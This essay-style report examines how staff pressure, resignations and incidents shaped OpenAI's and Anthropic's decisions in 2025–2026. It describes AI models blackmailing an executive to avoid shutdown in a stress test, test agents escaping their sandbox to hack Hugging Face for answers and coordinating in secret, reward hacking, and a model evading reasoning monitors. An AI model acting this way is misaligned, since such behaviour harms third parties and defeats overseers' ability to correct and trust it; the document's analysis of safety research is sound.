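Staff had more success with OpenAI's politics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, and it backs candidates who favour the AI industry. It said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Brockman later backed out of the second donation, according to press reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

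OpenAI employees criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. The super PAC expected the second payment in the first quarter of 2026, but it didn't arrive. In a May interview, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed staff a draft blog post about political activity. The published post stated that no outside political group spoke for the company.

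Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt "terrible" about how much the group had distracted people at OpenAI. The public learned of this only at the end of September.

This is strong evidence that the staff influenced him. He was writing privately, he had little to gain from admitting that the donation had caused trouble, and the trouble he described was among employees. The missed payment makes this less certain, because he may have started to hesitate months before the message. He also left himself room to change his mind, saying he had no plans to donate "at this time". Staff weren't the only critics, and a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, attributed the reversal to pressure from both inside and outside the company.

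The employees' own money could have achieved much less. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. That amount is less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman withheld.

Still, the loss doesn't seem to have hurt Leading the Future much. It had also taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the group had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and had $34 million in hand. With that much unspent, another $25 million might not have changed any result.

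### Did researchers change OpenAI's lobbying?

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) claimed more broadly that a small number of elite researchers were reshaping the policies of OpenAI and other labs. They have this power because few people can do the most advanced work, and competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

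Employees said they had helped to move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill for independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" was what the company saw in its own technology and how fast the technology was advancing.

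Both explanations could be true, because the researchers are often the people who tell executives what the technology can do. Executives also had political reasons. Sources close to the companies told Curi that some regulation had come to seem inevitable, so the companies were trying to shape it to suit themselves. A company with no worried researchers might have done the same.

Some of the best evidence for the researchers' influence comes from people who disliked it. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington and that the company no longer led on policy there. The source had no obvious reason to flatter the staff, but a White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

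The evidence is therefore good for the cancelled donation and moderate for the two bills. The evidence on the bills would be stronger if someone published an earlier position paper opposing them and the staff objections that preceded the change. A company's support for a bill also doesn't necessarily make its models safer, particularly if the company helped to soften the bill first.

### Did any model wait?

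Effects on model development are much harder to find. In February 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left within days of each other and publicly warned about risks (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither departure visibly changed what the companies built, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause later that month.

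Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a far larger audience than Leike's from OpenAI. He announced it on 8 September 2026 in seven posts that accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. That made it hard to accuse him of speaking for money.

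Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, not safety. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data and gains much of its ability. He had come to share the safety researchers' fears, and he could describe the race from his own experience of building the models.

Several colleagues supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two years earlier, people still working at OpenAI had been willing to sign a much milder letter only anonymously. An employee who can publicly agree with a departing critic can warn people and still have a say in decisions, at least for as long as the employer tolerates it.

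Amodei answered within days. He wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. His direct reply is good evidence that the resignation affected what he said, and the resignation probably contributed to the statements on pacing that the leaders of four labs made that month. But Amodei continued the work, so only his statements changed.

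David Robinson's departure from OpenAI shows how far apart the two sides could remain. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued for the kind of care that nuclear plants require. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards guaranteed failures that would grow as the systems became more capable.

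He objected to trial and error itself, so a better filter or a longer test wouldn't have answered him. OpenAI would have had to show that a system was safe before using it, which could mean long delays. The company replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, but a company using trial and error would be expected to do that, and the reply didn't address his argument. There is no reported link between his resignation and the three dismissals.

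Mills reported that by late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the labs' strongest models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. That delay matters more than OpenAI's requirements because it had already happened. But Anthropic didn't say how long the delay lasted or that staff protests had caused it, so it can't yet count as a success for the protesters.

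Keeping a model inside the company could also satisfy worried employees without removing much of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used unreleased models. A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, while customers and outside researchers have no chance to notice the unreleased model's faults. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". To reduce the risk, staff would need limits on training and internal use as well as on release, and those limits would cost the company more.

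### When the critics have left

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which leaves fewer people to complain. Researchers who resign from a frontier lab in protest can't take part in its next internal dispute over a launch.

The timing of resignations matters too. Suppose ten researchers at a fictional lab want to delay a model by three months. Losing all ten at once would set the model back by six months, so if they threaten to leave together, the lab is better off accepting the delay. Now suppose six of them have already resigned one at a time over the previous year, and the lab has replaced them. Losing the remaining four would set the model back by only one month, so the lab can ignore the threat. The six resignations may have made headlines, but they left the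 other four with less leverage.

OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in November 2023 by jointly threatening to leave. No comparable group has publicly threatened to leave a frontier lab unless it delayed a model. Such a threat would be harder to organise, because employees who would all defend their chief executive or the value of their shares may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

Leaving isn't always a loss to safety, though. Kokotajlo gained a public audience that he couldn't have had as an employee bound to silence. Leike joined Anthropic and continued his alignment research there. When Coxon resigned, the company lost someone who was making models more capable rather than someone who checked them. The exits of 2024 also didn't silence OpenAI's remaining staff, who were still able to embarrass its president two years later.

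The case for staying depends on what the job allows a researcher to do. Someone who can delay a launch, or give an outside auditor proper access, would lose that influence by resigning. Someone whose objections managers politely ignore gives up much less by leaving, and may lend the company credibility by staying. It can be hard for researchers to tell which position they are in, because in either one they can sincerely believe they are about to win the next argument.

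## Were builders moved by arguments or by their own models?

Safety-minded employees who stay at a lab can argue with colleagues about what future models might do, or show them what a current model has done. In 2003 Goertzel told Yudkowsky that he expected to learn about AI morality from experiments. Few such experiments existed for most of the next twenty years, so most of the evidence about persuasion concerns arguments.

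### What researchers made of the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviews focused on how researchers responded to arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, according to the announcement of the *AI Risk Discussions* website.

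Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other was a version of instrumental convergence, illustrated by the example of an AI that runs a company and must send people a short memo before each big decision. The AI has a reason to leave out anything that might lead people to stop it.

The researchers were split over both arguments. Those who rejected the second mostly said designers wouldn't give a system such incentives, or that people would supervise it. Of 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 showed some interest, and almost all of them first wanted to learn more or have a specific problem to work on. Steinhardt had predicted much the same at the 2013 strategy meeting.

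Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a good result for a single conversation, but the researchers were reporting their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. People who agree to a long conversation about the future of AI are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore an emailed invitation.

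It isn't clear how new these arguments were to the builders. A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* thought the first published interviews showed that many researchers already knew the arguments and held more nuanced views than safety researchers assumed. Gates had the impression that most of the interviewees hadn't thought much about such questions. The difference matters because explaining the arguments can help only people who haven't already heard and rejected them. Field's 2025 survey found that the least worried tended to know the least, but it couldn't separate people who hadn't heard the arguments from those who had rejected them either.

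In a second study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI risk. The researchers liked Steinhardt's essays best, which argue that larger models can behave in ways that smaller ones never did. Their least favorite was Carlsmith's long philosophical case for worrying about power-seeking AI. They generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, which fits the success of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But 28 people is a very small sample, and nobody checked whether the best-liked essay changed anyone's work.

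AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it wrote to people who had published at leading conferences, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 replies. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

That 5% is a rough figure. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely AI was to do this because people couldn't control it, and their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its median should have been no higher than the first. Only 15% of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

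OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second survey and the third. Respondents' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Researchers seem to have concluded from better models that powerful AI was coming sooner, but not that it was more dangerous. The share of respondents who wanted safety research given a higher priority had already risen from just under half in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and then barely changed. Each survey had different respondents, so some of this growth may reflect who had joined the field.

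For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts also interviewed a smaller group, mainly about which evidence they found most convincing, and asked about deception and power-seeking in particular. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar found many real cases of AI systems gaming their instructions, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. A sceptical builder could therefore accurately say that the most serious part of the case for AI risk still rested on argument alone.

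### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic tried to supply an example with a study called "Agentic Misalignment". It tested 16 models from several companies, each acting as an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the model to use this information.

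Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were each about 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it. Anthropic published an embarrassing result for its own model, which made the study harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

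Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, because the researchers had left the model few ways to save itself and had put the useful secret in front of it. Anthropic admitted both points and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to the 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes sign language. They thought both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on careful controls.

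Anthropic replied that a stress test is supposed to be extreme because it is meant to find failures before customers do. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the artificial setting may have made the model behave better. But Anthropic sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written, so something else about a run could have affected both what the model wrote about the situation and how it behaved.

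Changes at other labs are hard to trace to the study. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for similar faults that summer, but they had arranged this around the time the study came out. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might stop people from correcting them or shutting them down. Its announcement didn't credit Anthropic, and the company had worked on such problems for years. The demonstration gave safety-minded people a vivid story, but there is no sign that it delayed anyone's model.

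### The agents that left their test

The next example came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their safeguards to see their full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They also took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud computing company.

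OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in late August. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed they also had to show they had used the intended method. OpenAI's grading program didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

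Safety-minded researchers had worried about this kind of failure since before Minsky's Goldbach example, but the incident didn't confirm their whole theory. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood concluded the agents were chasing a score, not following a longer-term scheme. Some agents had refused to join in because they judged the attack unethical.

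Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The earlier signs had no such effect. In late May, about seven weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server. The security team repaired it, removed the exposed passwords and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realise that the agents had been cooperating.

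OpenAI also had automated monitors reading the reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", though it had already missed less obvious warnings from the same agents.

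### What the two labs stopped

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did or announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Reported three incidents of its own |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Halted some work on Astra, its next major model |
| 14 August | Anthropic | Said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Described a two-week pause in some training |
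| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted a large training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Released Astra |

OpenAI's two decisions had different causes. The training pause followed the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence that models trained this way would behave. OpenAI's safety framework hadn't required this, and the company said it now needed an approach that went beyond it.

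The framework led OpenAI to pause some of its work on Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and the framework requires safeguards for it even during development. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't yet have the stronger protections.

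The new precautions took computing power and time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's filters against weapons questions. OpenAI also said the security work had delayed its research.

The delays were short, though. The large training run restarted 38 days after the July disclosure, and Astra came out four weeks after OpenAI first suspected that it was Critical, by which time OpenAI had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that the safeguards were now good enough. In a test modelled on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its permitted limits, so a test based on a known failure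 was probably one of the easier ones to pass.

When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI had named monitoring as one of its three main safeguards only two weeks earlier. It released Astra anyway, on the grounds that the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place.

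### Anthropic's claim that it needed no pause

For a while, the two labs seemed to have switched roles. In mid-August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. Because of the recent incidents, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it wasn't slowing development broadly.

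Then Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, and had suspended outside tests of those models' hacking skills. These pauses had probably begun before Anthropic said in August that no pause was necessary. The two statements are strictly compatible, because the August one was about stopping all work on its most capable models, and Anthropic had stopped only some of their training. But anyone comparing the labs in mid-August would have thought their behavior differed much more than it did.

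Anthropic had a better case that some of its safeguards had worked. In February it noticed its model Mythos Preview learning to please an imaginary reviewer, and it threw away three days of training. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. To see what might have happened otherwise, its researchers later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the details OpenAI had published, that model tried to escape and attack other systems. None of the public Anthropic models they tested misbehaved as badly.

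These decisions are good evidence that a lab can respond to its own models before they hurt anyone. Anthropic was looking for reward hacking because it had missed it in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. Where it wasn't looking carefully, it did no better than OpenAI. An outside company running tests for Anthropic had left internet access on by mistake, and Claude models had broken into real systems as early as April. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July and said that OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had prompted the investigation.

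OpenAI's accident therefore changed the behavior of its closest rival, Anthropic, within days, which the blackmail study hadn't done in a year. Anthropic didn't have to accept any theory to act on it. The accident gave it something specific to check, and it found an accident of its own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) asked how sure Anthropic could be that it would notice the next one if it had needed a rival's accident to discover this one.

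### Other reasons to stop

A company whose software has just broken into another company has good reasons to switch it off, whatever its leaders think about AGI. The victim might sue, customers might leave and legislators might act. Some members of Congress were already pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Fear of liability could easily explain why OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet and helped Hugging Face investigate. It explains less well why OpenAI held back the largest training run until there was more evidence of alignment, since better network security would have dealt with most of the legal risk.

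Both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they wanted to look trustworthy. But the same motive seems to have led them to different choices. When they released models at the start of September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic promised far fewer interruptions, including 85% fewer on questions about medicine or biology (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, while another found his warnings credible. If a planned share sale could equally well lead a lab to be less cautious, it can't explain OpenAI's caution by itself.

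Government review probably had some effect. Both companies were taking part in a voluntary federal process whose details weren't public, and officials had already made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. A lab that expects officials to ask hard questions about a model has reason to find the problems first. But review gives a lab more reason to delay a release than to stop training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had also told a security conference that they were slowing down tests before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

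Staff may also have prompted the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had recently gone. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon suggested that the pauses were a success for the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The dates don't fit for OpenAI, but the statement may have made Anthropic's pause easier. Anthropic mentioned it only when discussing coordination between companies.

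### What the incident needed to have an effect

The events of May and early July suggest that misbehaviour doesn't persuade anyone by itself. When a server failed, OpenAI's staff treated it as a technical fault. To see it as a sign of misalignment, they needed to know what misalignment might look like and have someone assigned to look for it.

Once OpenAI did see the problem, much of what it used came from earlier safety work. It used the idea of reward hacking to explain the attack, and illustrated it with a program from a decade earlier that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Amodei had helped publicise that example in 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. METR and Redwood were available to investigate because safety-minded people had founded them years before. The Critical threshold that stopped some of the work on Astra dated from December 2023, when no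 model was close to reaching it.

The threshold is the clearest case of an old argument affecting a later decision. OpenAI didn't have to debate from scratch whether a model that good at hacking needed extra protection, and it acted within a day. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened less than a month earlier, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been as strict without it. Thezvi thinks labs take such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects them to work around a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. On his view, the incident may have mattered mainly because it made the danger described in the old document look real.

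Meta offers a rough comparison. In early August it disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into somebody else's system during a test by an outside company. By 2 September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs that had disclosed pausing training because of such incidents. Both had larger groups of worried staff and closer ties to outside safety researchers than Meta did. This fits the idea that an incident has more effect where people are already prepared for it, but Meta's incident may have been less serious, or Meta may have paused something without saying so.

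People who wanted a slowdown were pleased but wary. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the company's pause a positive sign and said pacing meant taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not just "ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

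The incident mostly moved people who already accepted much of the argument. Altman had signed the statement on extinction three years earlier. LeCun was still calling the fears science fiction in October 2026, three months after the attack. OpenAI's own account offers some support for his view, because the agents had no plan beyond passing a test, and monitors OpenAI already knew how to build would probably have caught them.
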